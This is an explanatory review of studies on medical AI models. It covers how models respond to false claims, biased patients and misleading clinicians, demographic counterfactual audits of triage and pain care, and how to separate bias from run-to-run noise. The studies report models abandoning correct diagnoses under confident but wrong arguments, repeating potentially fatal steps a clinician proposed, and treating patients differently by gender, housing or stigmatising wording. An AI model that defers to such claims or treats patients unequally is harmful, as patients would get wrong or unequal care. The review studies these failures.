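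Claims about local protocols are harder still. A hospital may really have an unusual rule about when to give nitric oxide, and a model relying only on its training can't verify it. The model can only flag that the rule conflicts with standard practice. Looking up general medical claims can help a great deal. On the benchmark's hardest questions, web search cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate from 81.5% to 16.1%, although each figure is based on only about 30 questions that the model had first answered correctly.

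The panel also reviewed one model response to each of the 89 questions and judged that 38.2% of the responses were wrong, relied on the false claim and could cause serious harm. The figure falls to 20.2% if both reviewers must independently reach this verdict. Neither percentage measures how often false claims lead to dangerous advice, because about 84% of the responses in this sample were wrong, far more than in the benchmark as a whole.

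### Patients who are sure of the wrong diagnosis

BiasMedQA, a 2024 test by Samuel Schmidgall and others, uses opinions and habits of thought where MedMisBench mostly uses invented medical facts. It adds a sentence favouring a wrong option to each MedQA test question, in the style of one of seven biases known from studies of human reasoning:

- Self-diagnosis: the patient believes in the wrong answer.
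- Recency: the doctor has lately seen a similar case with that diagnosis.
- Frequency: the doctor sees that diagnosis often.
- Confirmation: the doctor already favours it.
- False consensus: colleagues are said to agree.
- Status quo: it is the customary choice.
- Cultural bias: it fits a belief about the patient's background.

These sentences carry some information, since a competent colleague's opinion is evidence and a similar case last week matters a good deal during an outbreak. A model should adjust its estimates slightly for such remarks but give more weight to the clinical findings.

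A patient's fixed idea can also shape a whole conversation. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had GPT-4o mini play both ordinary and biased patients using the same MedQA cases. The ordinary patient described the case fully, while the biased patient had settled on a plausible wrong option, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest. The model acting as doctor could not see the written case and chose an answer after three rounds of conversation with the patient.

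| Model acting as doctor | Ordinary patient | Biased patient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% | 2.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 points |

All of these models are old, and Zuo and colleagues point out that their patient is more stubborn than most real ones. They also report that between 47% and 81% of the errors matched the patient's belief, depending on the model, compared with the one third they would expect by chance. That baseline is probably too low, because they made the most tempting wrong option the patient's belief, and a model would have chosen it fairly often anyway.

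A biased patient could cause errors by persuading the model or by giving it a worse history. A further experiment, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo held the conversation and o1-mini chose the answer from the transcript, helps to separate the two. With biased patients, this raised accuracy from 25.0% to 63.7%, so the transcripts usually contained enough information for a correct diagnosis, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed to use it. But o1-mini reached 78.5% with transcripts from ordinary patients. The gap of about 15 points suggests that the biased conversations also produced poorer histories, which o1-mini could not fully make up for.

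### Clinicians' reasoning

A doctor who consults a model often mentions a suspected diagnosis, and the model has more reason to trust a doctor than a patient. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this with 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran eight models at various reasoning settings, for 21 configurations in all. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps on its own. It was then given the case again with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

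When the clinician was an expert, the correct diagnosis appeared in the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of this gain probably comes from copying, because the expert's list included the correct diagnosis. When the clinician's list left it out, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average. The effect ranged from a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o to no meaningful change for Gemini 3 Pro.

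The misleading clinician also proposed harmful next steps, some of which independent doctors had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11.1%. These figures overstate the risk in a single consultation because they count a step as repeated if it appeared in any of the 20 runs. Across all the models, 32.1% of the potentially fatal steps appeared at least once, but 5.3% appeared in more than half of the runs.

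A model can avoid being misled by rejecting all advice, so Lopez and colleagues also measured whether models accept good advice. A clinician argued for the correct diagnosis when the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen correctly.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected after a good argument | Correct answers abandoned after a bad one |
|---|---|---|
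| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-80B, instruct version | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, thinking version | 11.9% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o gave in to almost any argument, so its agreement was worthless as a second opinion. The thinking version of Qwen3 resisted good arguments nearly as much as bad ones. A test using only false claims would rank it far above GPT-4o and miss its failure to accept correction. Testers therefore need true claims as well as false ones, just as they need relevant details alongside distractors.

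How a clinician spoke also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 73.9% of its correct answers when the clinician asserted a wrong diagnosis without giving reasons, but 42.9% when the clinician gave them. Perhaps the reasons gave it something to examine. GPT-5 without reasoning showed the opposite pattern, abandoning correct answers more often when the clinician gave reasons. In the earlier experiment, a note from the clinician admitting a lack of confidence restored most or all of the accuracy that three models had lost to misleading reasoning, and the models still benefited from expert advice. This suggests that the models treat a confident tone as evidence, which is sensible only if confident clinicians are more often right.

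### Reassuring relatives and ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health service, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a group led from Mount Sinai in New York began testing its advice on how urgently patients need care, as reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The group wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as test results. They made 16 versions of each of the 60 vignettes by varying the patient's race (Black or white), sex, obstacles to getting care, and a remark from other people about the symptoms. The service had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

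The remarks changed the AI's advice only in borderline cases, where doctors considered two levels of urgency acceptable. A remark such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% (8 of 240) to 13.3% (32 of 240). Thirty of those 32 were still within the acceptable range.

According to the paper's abstract, the effect came from family and friends who played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. But some of the remarks raised a false alarm instead, and only 21 of the 40 changes, counting those without any remark, were towards less urgent care. The evidence shows that other people's opinions can change a close decision, but not that a relative's reassurance will keep a patient with an obvious emergency at home.

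Race and sex had no statistically significant effect, but the test was too small to rule one out. The service recommended too little urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients, and the true difference could plausibly range from 8 percentage points in Black patients' favour to 14 against them. One vignette described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, with laboratory results. The service underestimated the urgency in four of the eight versions with a Black patient and one of the eight with a white patient, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Obstacles to care, such as poor insurance or lack of transport, had no significant effect either.

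News coverage focused on another result. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. The 64 responses came from just four vignettes, two about asthma and two about ketoacidosis, and 28 of the 33 errors were on the asthma vignettes. In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the service made no such errors.

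In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models the four emergency vignettes without the added remarks. The models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses to the original prompt, which demanded one of four letters. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the rate was 50% for free-text answers and 21% for single-letter answers. Every free-text "error" amounted to advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many told the patient to get help the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high or the breathing got worse. A doctor who reviewed some of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department.

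These findings make the 51.6% figure a poor estimate of how often the service misses emergencies. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the friends' remarks, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test. The forced choice may still matter for those results. In a borderline case, a slight change of emphasis can change which letter the service chooses, even if a free-text answer would have given the patient much the same advice.

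OpenAI objected to the test on similar grounds. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold and gave a misleading picture of real-world performance. According to Medical Economics, the company said the service is meant to ask follow-up questions and only a limited number of people could use it while work on its safety continued.

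The objection to single messages is fair, but conversation would not necessarily make the advice safe. KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* describes an Oxford study in which people discussed invented medical scenarios with chatbots. The participants identified the condition about a third of the time, and 43% made the right decision about what to do. OpenAI replied that the study used an older version of ChatGPT. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test that would address both complaints, in which the model may ask questions and the patient answers from a fixed script. Adding a friend's reassurance to half of the scripts would show whether the model asks about the symptoms or accepts the reassurance.

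## Changing who the patient is

A model can change its advice because of who the patient is, even when nobody has added a misleading claim or reworded the message. Researchers test for this with a counterfactual audit, which compares the care the model recommends for pairs of patients who differ only in a characteristic such as race, sex, income, housing or reputation. The method comes from labour economics. In an experiment published in 2004, employers called more often about résumés with White-sounding names than about otherwise identical résumés with Black-sounding names.

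*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) gives a typical pair. Keisha, a 59-year-old woman, comes to the emergency department with abdominal pain and rapid breathing. She rates her pain at 8, takes 46 breaths a minute and has an oxygen level of 97%. In the second version, the patient is DeShawn, a 59-year-old man with the same clinical details. The model places each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, which US hospitals use to decide whom to see first. The scale runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

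If DeShawn got level 2 and Keisha level 3, little in the vignette would justify the difference. But a difference in one pair could be due to chance, so the auditor needs many pairs.

### Labels, names and reference patients

An auditor can state the patient's race or sex, or let the model infer it from a name. A stated label is precise but conspicuous, and developers train models to respond carefully to any mention of race. Names are closer to what a real record contains, though they also suggest age, class and region. Manuel Tonneau and others ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' responses.

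A single name can also produce a false result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a later audit of pain treatment, gave each group two names. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, rated every other group's pain slightly higher than that of White men. Almost all of this gap came from one White man, Greg Baker, whose pain the model rated 0.13 points lower than other patients' on a scale of 0 to 10. The gap for the other White man, Todd Walsh, was 0.01 points. These differences are tiny, and nobody tested them formally. Still, an audit that used only Greg Baker could have reported that the model is biased against White men when it rates pain.

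The triage audit changed the name and the stated gender together, then tried each change separately on two models. With DeepSeek-V3.1, changing only the stated gender produced 157 pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level for every 100 in which the man did. Replacing a name with another of the same race and gender produced no such slant. Changing both the name and the stated gender raised the figure to 215, so the stated gender accounts for much of the slant and a matching name strengthens it.

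Gemini 3 Flash's results are harder to explain. Changing the patient's gender and name together altered 11.7% of its answers, but changing either one alone altered 18% to 19%. Young and Matthews suggest that the model's answers are more stable when the name matches the stated gender. That can't fully explain the difference, because the names also matched when only the name was changed. A different hosting service ran the single-change tests, which may account for some of the additional altered answers.

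The choice of reference patient can by itself make a bias appear or disappear. Suppose a model orders a scan for 20% of patients whose race isn't mentioned, 25% of patients labelled White and 25% of patients labelled Black (the figures are invented). The Black label seems to add five percentage points if the reference patient has no race label, but it adds nothing if the reference patient is labelled White, because the model is responding to any mention of race.

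An unlabelled patient may not be neutral either. Tsintsiper and colleagues removed every sign of sex from their 50 vignettes and made four models guess the patient's sex. GPT-4o mini guessed that the patient was a woman in 70% of its answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in a little over a third. All four models guessed that every psychiatric patient was a woman and every cardiology patient was a man. GPT-4o mini always declined to guess when the instructions allowed it, so a forced guess doesn't prove that a model assumes a sex in ordinary use, but these results are a reason to compare labelled patients with each other as well as with unlabelled ones.

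An audit can miss a bias because of the decision it measures. In a pilot for the pain audit, the vignettes gave the patient's own pain rating, and the models had to assess the pain themselves. Two of the four models repeated the patient's rating every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of their answers. Copying the rating hides any bias in how a model would assess pain without it. Young and Matthews therefore removed the ratings and described what an observer would see, such as a man pacing the room or guarding his leg.

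### Urgency, tests and mental health in emergency care

The best-known audit, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), covers four emergency decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 cases that gave the patient's age but no other social description. Nine other models then received each case 24 times, once unchanged and once with each of 23 descriptions of race, income, housing, gender identity or sexual orientation. They decided how urgent the case was, which tests to order, whether to admit the patient, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. The preprint reports 432,000 answers. The version published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025 is larger, with 1,000 cases, half of them real, 32 patient descriptions and over 1.7 million outputs.

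The preprint gives these examples of how a description changed a model's average score compared with the unlabelled patient:

| Decision | Patient | Model | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health assessment | Homeless | GPT-4o | +73.3% |
| Mental health assessment | Transgender man | GPT-4o | +40.6% |
| Level of care, from outpatient to intensive care | Homeless | Phi-3.5-mini | +13.6% |
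| Tests, from none to advanced imaging | High income | Qwen-2-72B | +7.4% |
| Urgency | Homeless | Gemma-2-9B | +3.0% |
| Urgency | Black or Native American | Llama-3.1-70B | +2.7% |

Surprisingly, these models mostly recommended more urgent and more invasive care for marginalised patients, whereas clinicians have often given them less treatment. The extra care isn't necessarily a benefit. If a model recommends a mental health assessment for a transgender man with a broken wrist, but not for anyone else with the same injury, he gains nothing from the assessment, and it may distract from the injury.

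Not every change in the table is a bias. Admitting more homeless patients may be justified, because homelessness matters for discharge. Ordering more CT scans for rich patients is much harder to defend, since the need for a scan doesn't depend on income.

The evidence about urgency is the weakest. Nine models and 23 descriptions make 207 comparisons for urgency alone, and about ten would be significant at the usual 0.05 level by chance if they were independent. Omar and colleagues found significant differences in only two models. With all the models combined, the share of urgent answers rose by 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points for Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients. The changes in mental health recommendations are far too large to dismiss as chance.

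*EQUITRIAGE* looked only at urgency, and mainly at gender, but it used real records of visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. It added invented first names and made 9,346 pairs, leaving out cases such as pregnancy and prostate complaints, where swapping the patient's gender would make no sense. The two middle columns below are calculated from the paper's flip rates and ratios.

| Model | Flip rate | Woman less urgent | Man less urgent | Flip rate with name, age and gender removed |
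|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

The flip rates are a poor measure of gender bias. For the last column, the researchers removed everything that distinguished the two versions. That should leave identical text, so those flips are presumably noise. Three of the models flipped about as often there as with the gender swap, or more often. Young and Matthews conclude that all five models respond to gender more than random variation can explain, but they repeated identical prompts with only one model, Gemini 3 Flash.

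The direction of the changes is better evidence, because random flips would not keep favouring one side. DeepSeek-V3.1 disadvantaged the woman more than twice as often as the man, and this slant disappeared when the researchers removed the name, age and gender. Overall, women lost out in 4.4% more of the pairs than men did. The difference was 1.7% for Gemini 3 Flash. For Nemotron, despite its very high flip rate, men lost out in only 1.8% more of the pairs than women did.

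The slant was strongest for chest pain, where DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Men tend to have heart attacks younger than women, but that would justify a slant mainly in younger patients. In Gemini 3 Flash's answers, the slant was absent under 45 and grew with age, and from 65 upwards women got the less urgent level about twice as often as men. These age figures cover all complaints, so they are indirect evidence about chest pain. The evidence is clearer for abdominal pain, where DeepSeek-V3.1 more often treated the woman as less urgent, even though ectopic pregnancy is a reason to treat some women more urgently than men.

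Checking outcomes alone would not have revealed this bias. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the clearest bias against women in the audit, yet at each urgency level it assigned, the proportions of women and men who went on to need a hospital bed differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

### Pain treatment

The audit of pain treatment, which appeared in November 2026, found almost no differences between demographic groups. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, since some models ran with reasoning both on and off. They used six acute-pain cases, drafted with an AI model and not reviewed by a clinician, and 50 cases from Q-Pain, a clinician-written collection. They tested seven of the configurations on only the first six cases. Each patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, identified by either a label or a name. The researchers compared every group with White men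 on the same case.

None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Before correction, 25 had p-values below 0.05, whereas about 69 would be expected by chance if the tests were independent. They were not independent, because they shared the White man's answers. On the Q-Pain cases, no group's average pain rating differed from the White man's by more than 0.17 points out of 10. Six differences remained significant under a more lenient correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients, with a higher pain rating or more frequent offers of an opioid.

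The result for opioids is less certain. With the six cases, the audit could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. With the 50 Q-Pain cases, most of the differences were clearly smaller than 10 points, but for a few the plausible range reached about 16 points. A 16-point difference would be larger than some gaps in human care, such as the 11-point gap in one emergency-department study of abdominal pain, where 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid.

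The Q-Pain cases also make some biases hard to see. The clinician's answer to all 50 is to offer the opioid at the low dose, so there is no case in which a model should refuse. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left almost no room to offer it more often to any other group.

The models differed greatly. The table shows how often some of them offered an opioid, and how often they recommended the high dose, when the label described a White man.

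| Model | Offered an opioid | Recommended the high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 12B, hosted copy | 76% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | 97% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 12B, compressed local copy | 74% | 6% |

The recommended treatment therefore depended far more on the model than on the patient's race or sex. Even two copies of Gemma 3 12B differed in the doses they recommended, perhaps because of the compression or because they ran on different software. Equal treatment is also not evidence of good treatment. Llama 3.2 3B's pain rating for each of the six acute-pain cases stayed the same whoever the patient was, so it passes a fairness test on pain ratings, but it recommends the high dose for nearly everybody.

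### Stigmatising words and social history

Clinicians often differ in how respectfully they describe the same patient, and the next person to read the record sees their wording. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether this wording changes a model's treatment decisions. They wrote one neutral vignette for each of four stigmatized conditions: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia (a disorder that causes widespread pain). They then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with versions that expressed doubt, blame or contempt. For example, they changed a statement that a man "still has 10/10 pain" to one that he "is insisting" he does.

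The model chose among four treatments, each with a score. For sickle cell pain, these were ketorolac, which is not an opioid (0); morphine (50); a small dose of hydromorphone, a stronger opioid (50); and a large dose of hydromorphone (100).

All nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose less intensive treatment when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single sentence caused a significant change, and the effect grew as the researchers added more. Expressions of doubt reduced treatment intensity the most. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia patients, plausibly because no blood test or scan can confirm what they report. Stigmatising language had a much larger effect than the patient's name, age, gender or race, although adding 21 phrases also changes the notes much more than adding one word about race.

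Some of the replacements change the facts as well as the tone. In one example, a patient who "sometimes" needs more oxycodone than prescribed becomes one who "frequently" overuses it. In another, pain limits the patient's movement in the neutral version, and poor effort limits it in the other. A doctor might reasonably respond to either change. The scoring also assumes that more treatment is better, which isn't always true of hydromorphone. The study uses only four vignettes. Huang and colleagues made 128 versions of each by varying the patient's identity, but 128 versions of one fibromyalgia case provide little evidence about other fibromyalgia cases.

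A 2026 study of emergency triage by Philip Jarrett and others, which Young and Matthews summarise, provides independent support. It linked changes in priority to patient outcomes to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. A psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, frequent visits and age all led models to make harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. The link to outcomes matters because drug use or a psychiatric history can be medically relevant, so a model may be right to consider them.

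### Diagnoses and exam answers

When a question has a known answer, an auditor can check whether one group gets more wrong answers than another. FairMedQA, a 2025 test by Ying Xiao and others, turned 801 vignettes into 4,806 counterfactual pairs and gave them to 12 models. Accuracy differed between groups by 3 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. With about 800 cases behind each group's score, chance could explain a gap of 3 points but not one of 19. Unlike a flip rate, a gap in accuracy shows which group gets more wrong answers, but it can miss changes in opposite directions because they cancel out.

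Tsintsiper and colleagues had no such answer key. They reported that 58% to 78% of the lists differed, but did not compare this with how often lists differed between repeats for the same sex. They had the data to do so, because they ran every version ten times before merging the ten lists into one. Splitting the male patient's ten runs into two groups of five and comparing them would have given this baseline.

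### Why the audits disagree

The audits disagree less than the headlines suggest, because they changed different things about the patient. Race had little effect on urgency in the emergency audit by Omar and colleagues, little effect on pain treatment, and no harmful effect in the study by Jarrett and others. Homelessness, psychiatric history and a doctor's scornful phrasing had larger effects wherever researchers tested them. These details carry some medical information, so a model's response to them is easier to excuse and harder to train away. Developers have also had more reason to train models to be careful about race than about scornful wording such as "insists".

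That training might explain why some models gave marginalised patients extra care. All six differences in favour of Black patients in the pain audit appeared with explicit labels rather than names. Young and Matthews suggest, but did not test, that models have learned to take care when a prompt states a patient's race. But the contrast between labels and names is less sharp than it looks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning off, rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher than White men's with labels and 0.14 points higher with names, but only the first difference passed the statistical test.

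The effect of changing the patient also depends on the task. In the pain audit, the case itself explained at least 79% of the variation in each model's Q-Pain ratings, which left little room for bias. Triage requires a choice between neighbouring levels, so a slight bias can change the result. The effect is strongest when a question asks the model to compare two patients directly. In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots which of two healthy ten-year-olds was more likely to become obese, with "all other conditions" equal. The chatbots chose the child from the poorer household in 40 of 42 decisions, and most of the chatbots usually chose the Black or Hispanic child over the White one.

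Those answers partly reflect real differences in how common obesity is. But the chatbots had to apply those differences to children whom the question described as otherwise equal. Wang and colleagues also found that Western models tended to pick the rural child and Chinese models the urban one, which suggests that the chatbots were drawing on what is typical in their training text. These results don't show that a chatbot would give either child different advice if a parent asked about that child alone.

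The age of the models explains some of the difference in results, but not all of it. Q-Pain found unequal treatment in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were built before models were trained to follow instructions and avoid offence. Cameron Young and others later tested GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases and found no effect of race or sex on pain ratings or opioid recommendations. Yet the newer Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 put women at a disadvantage in triage. None of these audits covers the strongest models of late 2026.

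The audits also treat random variation differently. A flip rate counts every random change as a response to the patient, which is how Nemotron 3 Super reached 43.8%. Averages are safer because random changes in opposite directions cancel out, but an auditor who compares enough averages will find some that differ by chance. The pain audit corrected for the number of comparisons and the emergency preprint apparently did not, so a difference of the same size could count as a finding in the preprint but not in the pain audit.

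The two audits by Young and Matthews come closest to a direct comparison because the same researchers ran both. They found a bias against women in triage but none in pain treatment. However, no model appears in both audits, which used different versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1. Running DeepSeek-V3.1 on the pain cases, or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the triage pairs, would show whether the task or the model caused the different results.

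## Telling bias from random variation

Models can give different answers to the same prompt. When a model recommends less care for one of two otherwise identical patients, the detail that the tester changed may be the cause, but a single pair isn't enough to show this. The tester has to know how often the model's recommendation changes when the prompt stays the same, and whether changing the detail leads more often to less care or to more.

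### Why identical prompts get different answers

Much of the variation is deliberate. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the answer repeatable.

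A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, because computers round their sums and the result can depend on the order of the additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. These rounding errors can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" beat "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run and lost by 46.64% to 46.65% in another. A different word early on can change the rest of the answer. At temperature 0, one small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size.

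Batch size matters because a server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how the hardware splits up its sums. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent an open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This change slows processing, and in a separate test on a smaller model it increased the time for a batch of work from 26 seconds to 42.

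People who use a commercial model through a service usually can't apply this fix, and many can't set the temperature. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) tested seven models, each through two services. The study sent 70 requests, each asking whether a medical device's documents met a requirement, and repeated each one five times a day for two days. Eight of the 14 model-service combinations rejected temperature 0 and four ignored it. Twelve changed at least one verdict. On the first day, through their developers' own services, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 requests and GPT-6 Astra on six. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a verdict within a day, but it changed one or two between the two days.

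Medical questions produce the same kind of variation as these requests, which are not patient cases. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), each model answered 1,273 questions three times. All three answers matched for 92.3% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model.

### Measuring the noise floor

To measure the noise floor, a tester runs the same case several times and compares every pair of answers. If *k* of *R* runs recommend admission, the share of pairs that disagree is

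*k* × (*R* − *k*) ÷ [*R* × (*R* − 1) ÷ 2].

Running the model ten times on the same unchanged case gives 45 pairs of answers. If three of the ten answers recommend admission and seven don't, 3 × 7 = 21 pairs disagree, or 47%. The average of this percentage over all the cases is the floor, meaning the disagreement to expect from random variation alone.

A flip rate compares two answers to each case, so the baseline for random variation must also compare two, by measuring how often two runs of the same request differ. The share of cases whose answer ever changed is not a suitable baseline, because it can only grow as the tester adds runs. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict at least once on 16% of Suzuki's requests, but two runs picked at random differed only 8.1% of the time.

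Test scores can hide this variation. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents, which carry out a task in several steps, by having them write medical orders in a simulated record system. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B's orders differed across five runs of the same task in all 43 tasks where it ordered anything. In 22 of those tasks, the benchmark failed all five runs.

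The same group built FairMedAgent, a program for testing whether such agents treat patients equally. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) used it in August and September 2026 to measure how much six models' decisions vary when the patient stays the same. The agent works through each case in stages, from urgency and tests to admission, pain relief and referral. For the main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers ran 16 invented cases ten times each and compared six yes-or-no decisions between runs. The decisions differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%. The table compares this model with two of the others.

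| Decision | Main model | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 2.2% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Give an opioid | 2.5% | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| Refer to another service | 7.5% | 0% | 33.1% |
| Rate as highly urgent | 7.6% | 26.5% | 43.9% |
| Admit | 14.2% | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Urge caution over a controlled drug | 17.9% | 14.7% | 14.9% |
| All six decisions | 8.7% | 9.5% | 21.5% |

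Across the six models, the floor for all decisions combined ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The models at the two extremes, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 mini, are almost the same size, so a tester can't guess a model's floor from its size.

A single pooled floor is misleading because it describes none of the decisions well. Suppose an audit of the main model found that changing the patient's race flipped 8% of its intensive-care decisions and 15% of its warnings about controlled drugs (both figures are invented). The intensive-care result looks like noise against the pooled floor of 8.7%, and the drug result looks like bias. But the intensive-care flips are nearly four times as common as expected from that decision's own floor, and the drug flips are slightly rarer than expected from theirs. The separate floors are also rough, because there are only 16 cases. Their 95% intervals are 0% to 6.7% for intensive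 care and 6.4% to 29.6% for drug warnings.

The noise floor also depends on the mix of cases. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, all ten runs agreed, so all the noise came from the other 21. A floor measured on easy cases will be too low for an audit full of borderline ones. Some of the noise may also come from the prompt, which gave no criteria for when a controlled drug calls for caution, so the models may have applied different criteria from run to run.

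A tester can reduce the floor by setting the temperature to 0 or by taking the majority answer of several runs. At temperature 0, the floor fell to zero for three of the four models the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model on a commercial server kept a floor of 2.3%. Taking the majority answer of five runs removed 39% of the main model's floor. Both methods, however, change the system under test. If a model recommends intensive care in 51% of runs for one patient and 49% for another, it treats them almost alike. Taking the more common answer would make it look as if one patient always gets intensive care and the other never does. An audit should therefore use the hospital's settings.

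### Reading a flip rate against the floor

A flip rate above the floor suggests that the changed detail had some effect. A flip rate at the floor is much weaker evidence that it had none, for a reason that Bellibatlu and colleagues set out exactly. Suppose a model recommends admission with probability *p* for one version of a case and *q* for the other. The two answers differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which works out as

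expected flip rate = average of the two versions' floors + (*q* − *p*)².

With *p* = 30% and *q* = 40%, the floors are 42% and 48%, which average 45%, and the expected flip rate is 45% + 1% = 46%. A ten-point difference in care, which would matter a great deal to patients, adds only one point to the flip rate.

The tester also needs to measure the floor for both versions. With *p* = 60% and *q* = 80%, the first version's floor is 48% and the expected flip rate is 44%. A tester who measured only the first version's floor would find fewer flips than they expected from noise alone, even though care differed by 20 percentage points.

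A pilot run of FairMedAgent shows the opposite mistake. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, changed six of 24 decisions. That looks alarming until one learns that repeating the original description changed five of 24. (One prompt in the reference run had different wording, so neither count is clean.)

### A worked example

In an invented example, a tester gives a model 400 different cases, each in two versions, and collects one answer per version. The recommendation flips between versions in 48 cases, or 12%. The floor, which is how often the recommendation flips when the same version is run twice, is 9% averaged over both versions, so random variation alone should produce about 36 flips.

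The 12 extra flips suggest bias, because if the floor were exactly 9%, chance would produce 48 or more flips in only about 3% of such tests. But the floor is an estimate, and if the true figure is 11%, noise would account for 44 of the 48 flips.

The direction of the flips is more informative, and McNemar's test measures it without needing the floor. The test ignores the 352 pairs in which nothing changed. If the changed detail has no effect in any case, each flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With *b* flips towards less care and *c* towards more, the statistic is

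(*b* − *c*)² ÷ (*b* + *c*).

| | Lopsided result | Even result |
|---|---|---|
| Flips towards less care | 34 | 24 |
| Flips towards more care | 14 | 24 |
| Flip rate | 12% | 12% |
| Net shift towards less care | 5 points | 0 points |
| McNemar's statistic | 8.3 | 0 |
| p-value | 0.004 | 1 |

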